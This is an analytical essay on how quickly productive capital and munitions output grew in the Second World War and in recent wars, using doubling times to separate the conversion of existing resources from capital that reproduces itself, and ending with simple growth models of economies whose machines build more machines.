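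Much of this building came early. In *Arsenal of Democracy*, Hacker (2025) describes how the government used the country's manufacturing expertise to build and staff munitions plants where none had existed, and says that most were running before the United States entered the war. Spending on the wider factory-building programme peaked somewhat later. It rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942, then declined after the third quarter of that year. The expansion of aircraft manufacturing capacity was virtually complete within a year of Pearl Harbor.

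If the Defense Plant Corporation's $7 billion bought 10 to 13 per cent of industrial capacity, $26 billion would have bought roughly 37 to 48 per cent at the same cost per unit of capacity. Munitions made up about 40 per cent of manufacturing output in 1944, so the new plant may have been about as large as the munitions sector itself. But many weapons came from old plants, and some of the new ones made steel, aluminium or fuel for the whole economy. Wartime building was also expensive, which inflates the estimate. Even so, new plants clearly accounted for more than a small share of wartime production. Even the Institute for National Strategic Studies study, which attributes much of the surge to conversion, acknowledges that conversion alone would not have produced all the munitions needed.

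### Three sources of wartime plant

Growth in productive capital compounds only when factories built earlier in the war make the steel, machines and equipment for later ones. A government can also convert existing factories, or hire builders and machinery makers who used to serve civilian customers to put up new ones. New plant is therefore not in itself a sign of compounding growth.

If existing builders add the same number of war plants every year, the stock's growth rate falls as the stock grows. If the war plants also build more plants, the stock follows the equation given earlier for a self-reproducing sector with outside help, and its growth rate never falls below the rate at which the plants reproduce.

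Early on, the two cases are hard to tell apart. Builders who can finish 10 factories a year will have built 10, 20, 30 and 40 factories after one, two, three and four years. If every finished factory could also equip half a new factory a year, the totals would be 10, 25, 47.5 and 81. Both economies have 10 factories after the first year, and both have very short doubling times at that stage because they started from nothing. The second economy pulls ahead only later, and its factories can't make tanks while they are equipping other factories.

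The United States built its war plants largely with crews that would otherwise have done civilian construction. Private nonfarm housing starts fell from 533,200 in 1941 to 114,600 in 1944. Field also reports that the stock of roads, bridges, water systems and similar public works grew by only 0.15 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948, down from 4.17 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941. Construction crews switched from houses to bomber plants much as car plants switched to war production. The bomber plants added to productive capital, but the country could increase the number it built each year only while it still had civilian construction to cut or idle builders to hire.

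### The whole capital stock

The table below shows both sides of this exchange, using Commerce Department estimates, published in 1970, of the total stock of nonfarm business capital after depreciation. It separates privately owned plant from plant that the government owned and companies ran. The doubling times are calculated from each year's growth.

| Year | Privately owned ($bn, 1958 prices) | Government-owned ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Doubling time, government-owned | Doubling time, total |
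|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 192.0 | 0.8 | 192.8 | | |
| 1941 | 195.9 | 5.9 | 201.8 | 4 months | 15 years |
| 1942 | 190.1 | 21.0 | 211.1 | 7 months | 15 years |
| 1943 | 182.4 | 36.7 | 219.1 | 15 months | 19 years |
| 1944 | 178.9 | 44.8 | 223.7 | 42 months | 33 years |
| 1945 | 181.8 | 50.2 | 232.0 | 73 months | 19 years |
| 1940–45 | ×0.95 | ×63 | ×1.20 | 10 months (average) | 19 years (average) |

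Government-owned war plant, a true stock of productive capital, doubled every ten months on average, six times in all. Munitions output doubled at the same rate between 1940 and 1944. The yearly additions to plant were $5 billion, $15 billion, $16 billion, $8 billion and $5 billion. They grew while builders were moving over to war work, levelled off and then shrank. If the new plant had been reproducing itself, the additions would have kept growing along with the stock. A forecaster who looked only at the average doubling time could miss this slowdown.

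The total stock grew by 20 per cent in five years, which is about a quarter of a doubling. Private capital shrank by $17 billion between 1941 and 1944 because companies could not replace everything that wore out. The decline offset more than two-fifths of the new government plant in those years.

Even 20 per cent is probably too high, because the Commerce Department used standard depreciation formulas, while many factories ran two or three shifts a day during the war and put off repairs. Field mentions Higgs's argument that this made the depreciation allowances too small. Nobody has measured the extra wear. If it took $10 billion off the 1945 stock, growth since 1940 would be 15 per cent and the doubling time about 25 years.

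Other official series would make the growth look much faster because they count weapons as capital. The national accounts record $128.7 billion of gross military fixed investment from 1941 to 1945. Less than a fifth went into structures, and more of that went to bases, airfields and other military facilities than to industrial buildings. Most of the rest was spent on bombers, tanks, warships and other weapons, which were durable but could not produce anything.

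In 1969 Robert Gordon made a correction in the opposite direction, pointing out that the standard figures for private capital left out most of the plants that the government had paid for and companies ran. His later estimates, which also allow for highways and for older equipment that firms kept in service, show capital input rising by 28 per cent between 1930 and 1944, instead of falling by 7 per cent. The difference matters a lot for explaining wartime output, but the rise still implies a doubling time of about 39 years, although that period includes the whole Depression.

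Manufacturing capital grew faster than the total. Field's growth rates for 1941 to 1948 imply a doubling time of about 18 years for private plant alone, and about ten years with government plant included. Growth was much slower between 1929 and 1941, when private manufacturing capital grew by 1.11 per cent a year, which implies a doubling time of 62 years. Even the ten-year doubling time is twelve times as long as the average for munitions.

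### Machine-tool output

Machine tools are the best example of capital used to make more capital, because they cut the parts of almost every other machine, including other machine tools. Field reports that the United States made about 7,000 a year during the Depression, 110,000 in 1940 and 185,000 in 1941. Production peaked in August 1942 at an annual rate of 365,000.

The Depression figure probably applies only to the worst years. *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze 2013) puts machine tool sales at about $100 million a year from 1929 to 1938, enough to buy more than 20,000 machines a year at the average 1940 price. Between April 1942 and June 1943, sales averaged $100 million a month.

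Growth from 1940 onwards is better documented. TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, using figures from the toolmakers' association, put the value of output at $450 million in 1940 and $775 million in 1941, and forecast $1.5 billion for 1942. Between 1940 and 1941, output doubled every 15 or 16 months, whether measured by number or by value. If the forecast was right, the doubling time fell to about 13 months between 1941 and 1942. Munitions output was doubling in less than eight months in the first period and less than six in the second, so capital goods makers were expanding about half as fast as arms makers.

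Toolmakers were cautious about adding capacity. TIME reported early in the boom that the industry had "a wholesome fear of overexpansion" and that many firms were telling customers they might have to wait a year or more. Some of the extra output came from conversion within the capital-goods industries. The toy maker Kingsbury, for instance, stopped making toys and built machinery to produce rifle bolts and shell casings, according to the trade magazine American Machinist.

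Some new machine tools must have gone to toolmakers, who would have used them to make more machine tools, but the output figures don't separate these from the machines that went to arms factories. Field thinks that few of the machines in arms factories could have been used this way. A machine that can only bore one kind of engine block can't help build another machine, and Field writes that American arms factories relied overwhelmingly on single-purpose machines. He adds that most of these were scrapped after the war, and that multipurpose tools were used mainly in the toolmakers' own shops.

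Ristuccia and Tooze's counts give some reason to doubt Field's description. In 1945 only 2.6 per cent of American machine tools fell outside the standard types. Turret lathes, which a skilled operator can set up for different jobs, more than doubled, from 47,908 in 1940 to 101,912 in 1945. The two accounts may be compatible, because an ordinary lathe with fixtures for a single part is a single-purpose machine until the fixtures are removed. But it could then do other work, so the wartime stock could probably have supported more machine building than Field's description implies.

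The country stopped well before it reached that limit. Machine-tool production was falling by late 1942, and by 1944 it was less than half its peak rate. Munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, according to another chapter of the Institute for National Strategic Studies (1996) study, more than a year after machine tools. The American government wanted weapons, so once the arms factories had enough machines, it let the steel and labour go elsewhere. The fastest possible growth of capital would have required toolmakers to keep making tools for other toolmakers. The war record therefore cannot show how fast the machine stock would have grown under continued reinvestment.

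The August 1942 rate gives a rough idea of what toolmakers could produce at full capacity. At that rate, and with no machines exported or scrapped, they would have needed about two years and seven months to make as many machines as the country's metalworking firms had in 1940.

### Counting machines in the United States and Germany

American Machinist surveyed metalworking firms every five years and published estimates of how many machines they had. The 1935 survey scaled up the results of 10,000 questionnaires, which seem to have covered between 15 and 50 per cent of the workers in each industry. The samples were large, but nobody can check whether the firms that did not reply differed from those that did.

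The count fell during the Depression, from 1,048,000 in 1930 to 941,000 at the start of 1940, and then rose to 1,518,000 by the end of 1944. Ristuccia and Tooze also give a lower 1940 figure of 896,000 without explaining the difference. At its wartime growth rate, the stock would have doubled in 6.6 to 7.2 years, depending on which 1940 figure is used. A simple count treats a small bench lathe the same as a large automatic machine, and American firms were buying expensive types. When Ristuccia and Tooze weight the machines by 1942 American prices, the increase is 86 per cent instead of 61, and the doubling time falls to 5.6 years.

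A few specialised types grew much faster than the stock as a whole. In five years, the number of precision boring machines rose more than sixfold, and the number of thread grinders, which finish screw threads accurately, rose nearly eightfold. Ristuccia and Tooze call these "bottleneck tools" because arms output could not grow without them. Even thread grinders, the fastest-growing type on their list, took 20 months to double in number, and there were fewer than 800 of them in 1940.

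Germany's Statistical Office counted machine tools in 1935 and 1938 in even more detail, distinguishing 174 types. German metalworking firms had 990,000 machines in 1938, slightly more than American firms had two years later, and an estimated 1,565,000 at the end of the war. That growth implies a doubling time of about ten years.

The table divides the growth of metalworking between 1939 and 1944 into three parts, using Ristuccia and Tooze's indices of output and employment. The parts are measured in doublings, so they add up to the total, apart from rounding.

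| Metalworking, 1939–44 | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 2.20 | 1.02 |
| from more machine tools | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| from more workers per machine | 0.70 | −0.22 |
| from more output per worker | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The number of machines grew by almost the same proportion in Germany and the United States, although the German count starts in 1938 and so covers a longer period. American output nevertheless doubled more than twice as many times as German output. American firms increased the number of workers per machine by 62 per cent, mostly by running more shifts, while in German firms the number fell. New machines account for about two-thirds of the growth in output in Germany and less than a third in the United States.

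The American figure for workers per machine agrees well with a separate estimate by the War Production Board, which reported in 1945 that metal-products industries had used their facilities about two-thirds more intensively in late 1944 than before the war. The Board also estimated that, across all industry, higher utilisation had contributed nearly as much to wartime growth as new facilities had.

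Ristuccia and Tooze themselves calculate a much smaller role for capital. They attribute to it only 3 to 6 per cent of the growth in American metalworking output from 1929 to 1944, and 15 to 17 per cent in Germany. One reason is that they start in 1929. The American stock shrank in the 1930s, so most wartime purchases only restored what had been lost. Another reason is that they, like Field, give capital a weight of only 0.3. The table above gives machines full weight because it is meant to show how far output could have grown if each machine had kept producing the same amount. By both calculations, capital mattered less in the United States than in Germany.

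American investigators who studied the bombing of Germany concluded in 1945 that German firms had hoarded machine tools as protection against inflation, so that many of the tools were closer to savings than to productive capital. Ristuccia and Tooze reject most of this because the machines were mainly new and included a lot of equipment for mass production, but they allow that some hoarding probably took place. The fall in workers per machine is consistent with this, since some machines may have stood idle.

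Germany gave up some weapons production during the war to invest in capital goods that would let it produce more later. Ristuccia and Tooze suggest that for each machine tool it installed, Germany could have had another artillery piece, or a tractor to free workers for the front or for engineering.

### Speer and the German "armaments miracle"

Albert Speer became Germany's armaments minister in February 1942, and arms output roughly tripled over the next two and a half years. Historians long gave much of the credit to his reorganisation of industry. If they were right, arms output went through more than one and a half doublings in about 30 months largely because of better management.

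Tooze, Jonas Scherner, Jochen Streb and Lutz Budrass argue that part of this growth came from investment made before Speer took office. The machine counts partly support this view. Germany's stock of machine tools grew by about 41 per cent between 1930 and 1938, while the American stock shrank, and by 1938 a third of German machines were less than eight years old. Scherner's revised figures also show that earlier estimates missed much of the investment in war-related industries between 1934 and 1944. Budrass, Scherner and Streb describe continuous growth in output and productivity in the aircraft industry, which they attribute to fixed-price contracts, learning and greater use of outside suppliers.

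The published machine counts are not detailed enough to show how much of the growth after 1942 came from earlier investment, but they give no reason to think that factories finished under Speer were quickly building further factories. A doubling time measured only over the months of fastest output growth makes the process look faster than it was. If a government orders a plant in 1939 and the plant reaches full output in 1943, a calculation that begins in 1942 includes the extra weapons but leaves out most of the time needed to build the plant. The same applies to the United States, where factory building peaked in 1942 and munitions output peaked more than a year later.

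### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union is the clearest example of arms output rising without growth in productive capital. It lost territory, factories and more than two-fifths of its national income to the German invasion, but its munitions output roughly tripled between 1940 and 1944.

According to Harrison's figures, the war took 20 per cent of Soviet national product in 1940 and about two-thirds of national income in 1942. The share grew 3.3-fold while the economy shrank to less than 60 per cent of its former size, so the resources going to the war could have almost doubled. In doublings, the higher share added about 1.7 and the loss of income subtracted at least 0.7. Reallocation therefore accounts for more than the whole increase in the Soviet war effort up to 1942.

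This explains only part of the tripling of munitions by 1944. The economy also recovered somewhat after 1942, factories gained practice, and the government could spend more of its war budget on weapons. The Soviet Union lost a smaller share of its factories than of its territory, because the authorities had moved a great deal of machinery east ahead of the German army. The United States sent millions of tons of raw materials and thousands of machine tools, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies study. The machine tools added to Soviet productive capital, but American industry had built them.

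### How far "mostly conversion" holds

Whether conversion explains the wartime surge in production depends on whether the term means reusing old factories or, more broadly, moving existing resources to war work. In the narrow sense, it explains the output of American military trucks and jeeps, but only part of the output of tanks, two-fifths of which came from two new plants. It does not explain the output of ammunition, synthetic rubber, or much of the aircraft industry. By 1945, net additions since 1940 made up nearly two-fifths of all American machine tools, so much of the equipment was new even in metalworking, where conversion was easiest.

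The United States as a whole increased munitions output mainly by shifting resources from other uses. The rise in munitions' share of national output accounts for about 86 per cent of the growth in munitions. That figure includes both converted car plants and new shell-filling plants whose builders would otherwise have been building houses. The total stock of business capital grew by about a quarter of a doubling at most, while munitions output doubled more than four times.

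The Soviet case is more extreme, since reallocation also had to make up for lost plant. The claim is weakest for Germany, which had less left to convert by 1940 and relied more on machines bought before and during the war.

Plant built during the war probably produced a small part of the total plant in all three countries, though the evidence is much better for the United States than for the other two. New steel and aluminium works supplied some later factories, and some new machine tools were used to make other machine tools. But American factory construction and machine-tool output both peaked in 1942, so this kind of growth could compound for at most two or three years before the government switched the capacity to making weapons.

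## Stockpiles, imported parts and recent arms production

An army can receive more weapons even if nobody makes more of them, by taking old ones out of storage. Its deliveries in any year are

D = P + W,

where P is new production and W is withdrawals from the stock. W can rise very quickly, but the withdrawals of all years together can't exceed the usable stock at the start. Once the stock runs out, deliveries fall back to P.

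Suppose a country builds 100 tanks a year and has 1,000 old ones that its repair plants can restore. The plants return 200 in the first year and 400 in each of the next two. New production stays at 100 a year, but total deliveries rise from 100 to 300, 500 and 500, then fall back to 100 in the fourth year because no old tanks are left. Over the first two years, deliveries double about every ten months, the same average as American munitions output between 1940 and 1944.

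The boom is shorter if repairers strip some of the stored tanks for parts. If each restored tank uses up another for parts, the same yard yields only 500 tanks and is empty before the end of the second year. Refurbishment still needs some industry, because restoring a tank takes labour, engines and electronics, but factories cast and welded the hulls decades ago.

### Russian tanks since 2022

Russia inherited thousands of stored tanks from the Soviet Union. Jompy, a pseudonymous analyst who counts them in satellite images, puts the stock at 7,342 in February 2022 (Euromaidan Press, *Russia has drained 72% of its Cold War tank reserve*, 2026). Active units had about 3,000 tanks at the time. *Red Star Rising?* (Connolly, 2026), a study of Russian arms production to 2030, describes refurbishment of the stored vehicles as the main source of the army's tanks. Even T-55s, a design from the early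 Cold War, went back into service in secondary roles.

Only one Russian plant, Uralvagonzavod in Nizhny Tagil, is known to build tanks from scratch. The Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT), a group that studies the Russian military from open sources, estimates the yearly output of the plant's current model, the T-90M, in *How Many Т-90M Tanks does Russia Produce?* (2025). The best-known estimates of total deliveries come from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute. Its analyst Henry Boyd told reporters that Russia had put 1,000 to 1,500 tanks into service in 2023, at most 200 of them new, according to the South China Morning Post. For 2024, the institute estimated deliveries of more than 1,500 refurbished and new tanks and losses of about 1,400, according to a news report reprinted in The Lowdown Blog's *Negotiations Effect?* (2025).

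| Period | Tanks put into service (IISS) | T-90M output | Tanks taken out of storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | 60–70 | |
| 2023 | 1,000–1,500 | 140–180 | |
| 2024 | over 1,500 | 250–300 | 1,100–1,200 |
| October 2025 to June 2026, yearly rate | | about 250 | about 585 |

The T-90M figures up to 2024 and the 2024 withdrawals come from CIT. The last row uses Jompy's counts and leaked factory documents that Euromaidan Press cites. CIT's two figures for 2024 add up to 1,350 to 1,500 tanks, close to the institute's total, so new tanks made up about a fifth of deliveries. The two totals are less comparable than they look, because a tank can spend months in repair after it leaves storage, and some are removed only for parts.

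New production did grow quickly for a while. T-90M output grew fast enough to double in about nine months between 2022 and 2023, and in about fifteen months between 2023 and 2024, based on the midpoints of CIT's ranges and its preferred estimate of 280 tanks for 2024. The plant already had most of the capacity it needed. In the 2010s it had built as many as 140 tanks a year, mainly for export, on peacetime shifts. After 2022 it hired more people and began running three shifts around the clock. About half of the growth, measured in doublings, only brought output back to the earlier peak, and longer running hours could explain much of the rest. CIT expects a further large increase would need new assembly lines and many more modern machines.

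Analysts disagree about how many of these tanks are new. Michael Gjerstad of the IISS counted the plant's public shipment announcements and concluded that it would build only about 28 wholly new tanks in 2024, with the rest made from older T-90s. CIT objects that the plant doesn't announce every shipment, and that rebuilding on the scale Gjerstad assumed would have visibly depleted the army's older T-90s, which still appear at the front. The leaked documents also support the higher estimate, since they suggest about 250 new tanks a year. But if Gjerstad is right, Russia's tank supply has depended almost entirely on the old stock.

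That stock is now much smaller. CIT cites satellite counts of fewer than 3,500 stored tanks at the end of 2024. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s last 2,500 tanks are in very sorry shape* reports that Jompy found 2,478 by October 2025, most of them rusted and about fifty years old. On 9 June 2026 there were 2,088. Withdrawals therefore ran at roughly 100 a month until the autumn of 2025, much as in 2024, and then at about half that rate. At the slower rate, and with 250 new tanks a year, the total supply would be about 835 a year, about 40 per cent less than in 2024.

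Part of this fall may reflect lower demand. Confirmed losses fell from about three tanks a day in 2024 to roughly one a day by mid-2026, because Russia had begun to attack mainly with infantry to protect its tanks from drones. But Euromaidan Press reports that Moscow is still emptying the yards to build up a reserve for later in the war, which suggests that the condition of the remaining tanks is slowing withdrawals. The counts don't show how much each cause contributed.

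Jompy thinks only about 851 of the 2,088 tanks are worth restoring. According to UNITED24 Media, the analyst first excluded vehicles at a site that seems to be a transit hub, which left about 1,598, and then subtracted those that look stripped or have sat untouched for years. At the recent rate of withdrawal, 851 tanks would last until about the end of 2027. This estimate could easily be wrong. In June 2025 CIT expected Russia to run out of usable stored tanks by the end of that year. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported a similar view, that the yards held only scrap, though the military analyst Ivan Stupak told the paper it was "very premature" to say Russia had run out of tanks.

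The share of stored tanks that Russia could restore was hard to predict too. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2024) expected one in three or four stored weapons to return to service and the rest to supply parts. At that rate, about 1,800 to 2,450 tanks would return. The IISS figures imply that Russia refurbished at least 2,000 tanks in 2023 and 2024 alone, so either the stock was in better shape than expected or the figures include tanks repaired after returning from the front.

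The size of the current fleet is equally uncertain. According to www1.ru's *Russia built 1.3 times more tanks than the US* (2026), the IISS estimates that about 3,460 tanks are in service in 2026 and some 2,100 are in storage. Connolly estimates a combined total of 4,000 to 5,000 and calls his ranges indicative. Euromaidan Press (2026) suggests that Russia could soon field 4,700, but this assumes that the army restores all 5,100 tanks once thought recoverable. All three agree that the army has at least as many tanks as it had before the invasion, despite losing more than 4,000.

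Once the stock is gone, deliveries of each model will depend on new production. Uralvagonzavod can keep building T-90Ms. Russia can no longer make the T-80's gas-turbine engine, according to the armour researcher Andriy Tarasenko, cited by The Lowdown Blog (2026). Defence Blog's *Satellite imagery suggests Russia’s tank reserve is nearly gone* (2026) gives Jompy's estimate that the Omsk plant will run out of T-80s to upgrade within about twelve months. P is zero for the T-80, so deliveries would then stop.

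Russian artillery has drawn on its stocks in the same way. By Connolly's figures, the number of stored towed howitzers of five types fell from 10,925 in 2022 to 4,900 in 2025. Repairers took many of the missing guns apart for their barrels. Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia made about 2 million large-calibre rounds in 2024 and imported about 2.7 million from North Korea. The equation for deliveries therefore needs a third term, M, for imports. Unlike W, M has no fixed total, but it depends on the supplier's stocks and factories.

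### Ukrainian drones and the boundary of the system

Ukraine's best-known production success of the war is the FPV drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera. Production began in artisan workshops, without conventional factories, and grew to more than 2 million drones a year, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). The workshops could expand so fast partly because they assembled mostly imported parts. Other firms, many of them Chinese, had already built the plants that made the motors, cameras and batteries.

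An invented example shows how this affects the growth rate. Suppose the workshops raise output from 100,000 drones a year to 2 million in two years, doubling it about every five and a half months. Foreign companies already make enough motors for 20 million drones a year and sell most of them to other customers. If these companies make all the extra motors the workshops need, their output rises by 9.5 per cent in two years, which is a doubling time of about 15 years. If they divert motors from other customers instead, their output doesn't grow at all. Including the motor makers therefore gives a much longer doubling time than counting the workshops alone.

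The actual figures for cameras are more extreme. Denain and Rivière put world production at 7 billion a year, so 2 million drones with one camera each would need about 0.03 per cent of a year's output.

World drone production also grew much more slowly than Ukraine's. Denain and Rivière estimate that it multiplied by 1.11 a year before the war and by 1.32 a year during it, so its doubling time fell from 6.6 years to 2.5. They label the series as FPV drones, but the wartime rate is close to their estimate for all drones, so the series probably includes civilian drones too. A worldwide total counts parts only when they are used in finished drones. Including the stock of machines that make motors and batteries would probably lower the growth rate further.

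Ukraine could also make more of the parts itself. If the domestic share of a drone's value rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the value added in Ukraine would double twice even with no increase in the number of drones. The domestic share can rise only so far, as can the war share of national output.

The narrow boundary is useful to an army that wants to know how many drones it can have next year, provided the imports keep coming. But it is misleading for self-reproducing capital, because a workshop that buys its motors has low closure, meaning it makes only a small fraction of its own parts.

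### American and European artillery shells

The United States has sent Ukraine more than 3 million 155-millimetre artillery shells, the standard NATO size, according to UNIAN's *В США завод стоимостью $500 млн не смог изготовить ни одной детали* (2026). At the pre-war production rate of 14,000 a month, that many shells would have taken nearly 18 years to make. Most had to come from stock, and the army wanted to replace them.

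The US Army aimed to produce 100,000 155mm shells a month by October 2025. Starting from early 2022, this required output to double every fifteen or sixteen months. Output doubled in 2023, to more than 28,000 a month, and Shephard's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* reported that the army expected 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of 2024. Output fell far short of that. A spokesman later put the rate at 40,000 a month, and the army moved the target to mid-2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*.

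The Department of War's inspector general then examined the programme in *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). Output in March 2026 was about 36,000 a month, according to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026), so the earlier figure of 40,000 was either too high or a brief peak. An army representative confirmed in July that 36,000 was still correct, according to Portal Obronny's Polish article *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu* (2026). The average doubling time was three years from early 2022 to March 2026, but about six years when measured from the end of 2023.

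One plant forges and machines a shell's steel body, and another fills it with explosive. Fuzes and propellant come from elsewhere. The scarcest part, currently the body, limits the number of complete rounds. The army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but the extra capacity will raise output only if there are enough bodies to fill.

A new plant in Mesquite, Texas, was meant to close the gap by making 30,000 shell bodies a month. The army spent $469 million on the plant, which opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had made no bodies that met the contract's specifications. To save time, the contractor, General Dynamics, had bought machinery designed for the M107, a shell from the 1950s, and tried to adapt it to the newer M795. The conversion failed even though the two shells have the same calibre.

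All the growth in shell body production since 2022 has therefore come from three older plants, two in Pennsylvania and one in Canada. The inspector general expected them to reach a combined capacity of 71,000 a month by September 2026, according to ЦАМТО's *США не выполнили план по наращиванию производства 155-мм артиллерийских снарядов* (2026), a Russian trade summary. Actual output may well be lower. General Dynamics told Breaking Defense (2026) that it would finish the Mesquite plant with its own money, and UNIAN puts the sum at $200 million. Under the revised plan that Portal Obronny describes, Mesquite would make 20,000 bodies a month and other suppliers another 9,000, probably not before the end of 2028. If shell output reached 100,000 a month at that point, it would have doubled about every 29 months since early 2022.

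European shell output seems to have grown faster than American output. Denain and Rivière estimate that the two combined grew by a factor of 1.7 per year after the invasion, doubling every 16 months. American output grew by a factor of only about 1.26 per year up to March 2026. This comparison doesn't show that European output grew faster if the combined figure mainly covers the first two years, when American output was also growing quickly.

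### Patriot interceptors and other missiles

The PAC-3 MSE is a missile that the Patriot air-defence system fires at incoming aircraft and missiles. Its production more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, according to American defence department figures in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025). The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, delivered 620 in 2025, over 20 per cent more than in 2024 and over 60 per cent more than in 2023.

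In January 2026 Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon agreed to raise yearly PAC-3 MSE capacity from about 600 to 2,000 over seven years, or one doubling about every four years. Singsit (2026) reports in *Lockheed Martin to triple PAC-3 MSE missile output* that by July the company was planning to triple capacity by 2030. That would shorten the doubling time to about three years. The new goal is well above the 750 a year by 2027 that the company had projected two months before the agreement, according to Shephard's *Lockheed’s deal to triple PAC-3 MSE production opens doors to portfolio boost*. In September L3Harris, a supplier, received a $4.7 billion deal to help increase production. Giangreco (2026) reports in *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production* that demand still far exceeds supply.

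Loidolt compares the interceptor with three other guided weapons that the United States gave Ukraine. The table adds the shells, with doubling times calculated from the reported growth.

| Product | Period | Growth in output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | 2022–24 | over 100% | under 2 years |
| PAC-3 MSE | 2023–25 | over 60% | just under 3 years |
| 155 mm shells, US | early 2022 to March 2026 | 157% | 3 years |
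| GMLRS guided rockets | 2022–24 | 40% | 4 years |
| Javelin anti-tank missiles | 2022–24 | 14% | 11 years |

Production of the most complex weapon on the list grew fastest. Loidolt attributes this to the army's purchase of more than 1,000 of these interceptors between 2015 and 2021, and to a plant expansion that Lockheed began in 2019. Lockheed finished the expansion in late 2022, just as demand rose. Much of the wartime growth therefore came from capital that the company had decided to build three years earlier, as with the German armaments plants that reached full output under Speer.

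The United States had not bought a Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, for 18 years. Parts of the seeker, which guides the missile to its target, were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. Most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The Pentagon signed a contract for replacement missiles within 20 days of receiving the money in May 2022, but at the end of 2025 Loidolt still expected no deliveries before mid-2026.

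### Construction, orders and suppliers

A doubling time of about three years is far longer than the American wartime average of ten months for munitions, but much shorter than the 19 years the whole stock of American business capital would have taken to double at its wartime growth rate. New plant for a single product can grow much faster than that stock, as it did for American aluminium and synthetic rubber during the war, with doubling times under a year and a half. Production of shells and interceptors has grown more slowly than either, so the time it takes to build factories cannot fully explain the slower growth.

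Much of the difference is in how much each government was willing to divert from other uses. The army spent $4.5 billion on shell production between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). That is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of American national output over that period. No carmakers or housebuilders stopped work to free engineers and machine tools for shell plants.

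Uncertain orders also held companies back. Loidolt describes a long pattern of boom and bust in missile purchases, which leaves firms unwilling to pay for capacity that may soon stand idle. Carmakers had the same worry in 1940. The seven-year interceptor agreement is meant to remove it, and the Pentagon wants to give Lockheed's suppliers seven-year subcontracts too, according to Fletcher (2026), in *Lockheed to triple production of interceptor missiles in Pentagon deal*. In January, nearly four years after the invasion, the deal was still only a framework and needed a first contract and money from Congress.

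Suppliers are often the tightest constraint. A government study of 35 important munitions in the 2010s found that 98 per cent of the critical components from lower-tier suppliers had only one supplier. If that company falls behind, every missile that uses its part is delayed, and a replacement supplier has to show that its part works before manufacturers can use it. Solid rocket motors have delayed all four missiles in Loidolt's study. Lockheed had begun to build up a second motor supplier for GMLRS by 2021, but shortages still slowed production after the invasion.

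These delays are partly construction lag. A company that qualifies a new motor supplier is adding productive capital, even if most of the time goes into tests and paperwork rather than buildings. Mesquite had its building and machines by 2024 but still added nothing to output. Money can help start this work sooner and pay for several attempts at once, but the Stinger contract suggests that it does little to shorten the work after a long break in production.

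## How fast productive capital can reproduce itself

New shell and missile plants add to productive capital, but they make only shells and missiles, so none of their output goes into building more plants. An imaginary economy with only one good is the simplest case for seeing how fast capital could grow if its output did go into more capital.

### An economy with one good

Suppose the good is a machine that can build copies of itself, and the economy has K of them. Let v be the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, so that K machines build K/v new ones a year. If v is 2, a machine takes two years to build another. The economy installs a fraction i of the new machines and gives the rest to consumers, and a fraction δ of the stock wears out each year. The stock therefore grows at the rate

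g = i/v − δ.

This is the earlier equation for capital growth, with 1/v replacing utilisation times output per unit of capital in use. Trammell and Korinek (2023) use the same equation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of what full automation would do to growth. They describe 1/v as the number of machines a machine can build per year.

With v at 2, i at 20 per cent and δ at 6 per cent, g is 0.04 and the stock doubles in about 17 years. If the economy runs its machines for 50 per cent more hours, v falls to 1.33, g rises to 0.09 and the doubling time falls to under eight years. Growth more than doubles because replacing worn-out machines takes no more output than before. Reinvesting 60 per cent of output instead of 20, at the original hours, would cut the doubling time to just under three years, and both changes together would cut it to 1.8 years.

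Longer hours or a higher war share would raise arms output only once, but in the capital equation, longer hours or a higher reinvested share raise the growth rate for as long as they last. After ten years, a stock growing continuously at 0.04 per year is 1.5 times its original size, and one growing at 0.09 is 2.5 times.

No country gets close to a reinvestment rate of 60 per cent, mainly because machines need workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that extra factories would be of little use today because nobody would be free to staff them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. In the formula, v rises when machines outnumber the people who can run them, which is why K has to include robots and computers.

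### Many industries growing together

No real machine builds everything. A lathe needs steel, a steel mill needs electricity, and a power station needs both steel and machined parts. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which a set of industries can grow when each depends on the others.

Suppose an economy has two industries, engineering and steel, and every machine contains 10 tonnes of steel. A machine in an engineering works builds two machines a year if it gets enough steel, and a machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. Ten per cent of all machines wear out each year.

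An economy with 150 machines grows fastest with 50 in engineering works and 100 in steel mills. The works build 100 machines a year, using all 1,000 tonnes of steel the mills make. Fifteen of the new machines replace worn-out ones and 85 add to the stock. The stock therefore grows at 85/150, or 0.57 a year, and doubles in about 15 months. The economy can sustain this rate by putting two new machines into steel for each one it puts into engineering.

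With the proportions reversed, the mills make only enough steel for 50 machines. Three-quarters of the engineering capacity stands idle and growth drops to 0.23. An economy can therefore grow at the maximum rate only with one particular mix of industries, and if it has a different mix, it has to correct that first. If free steel came from outside the economy, the engineering works by themselves could double in under four and a half months.

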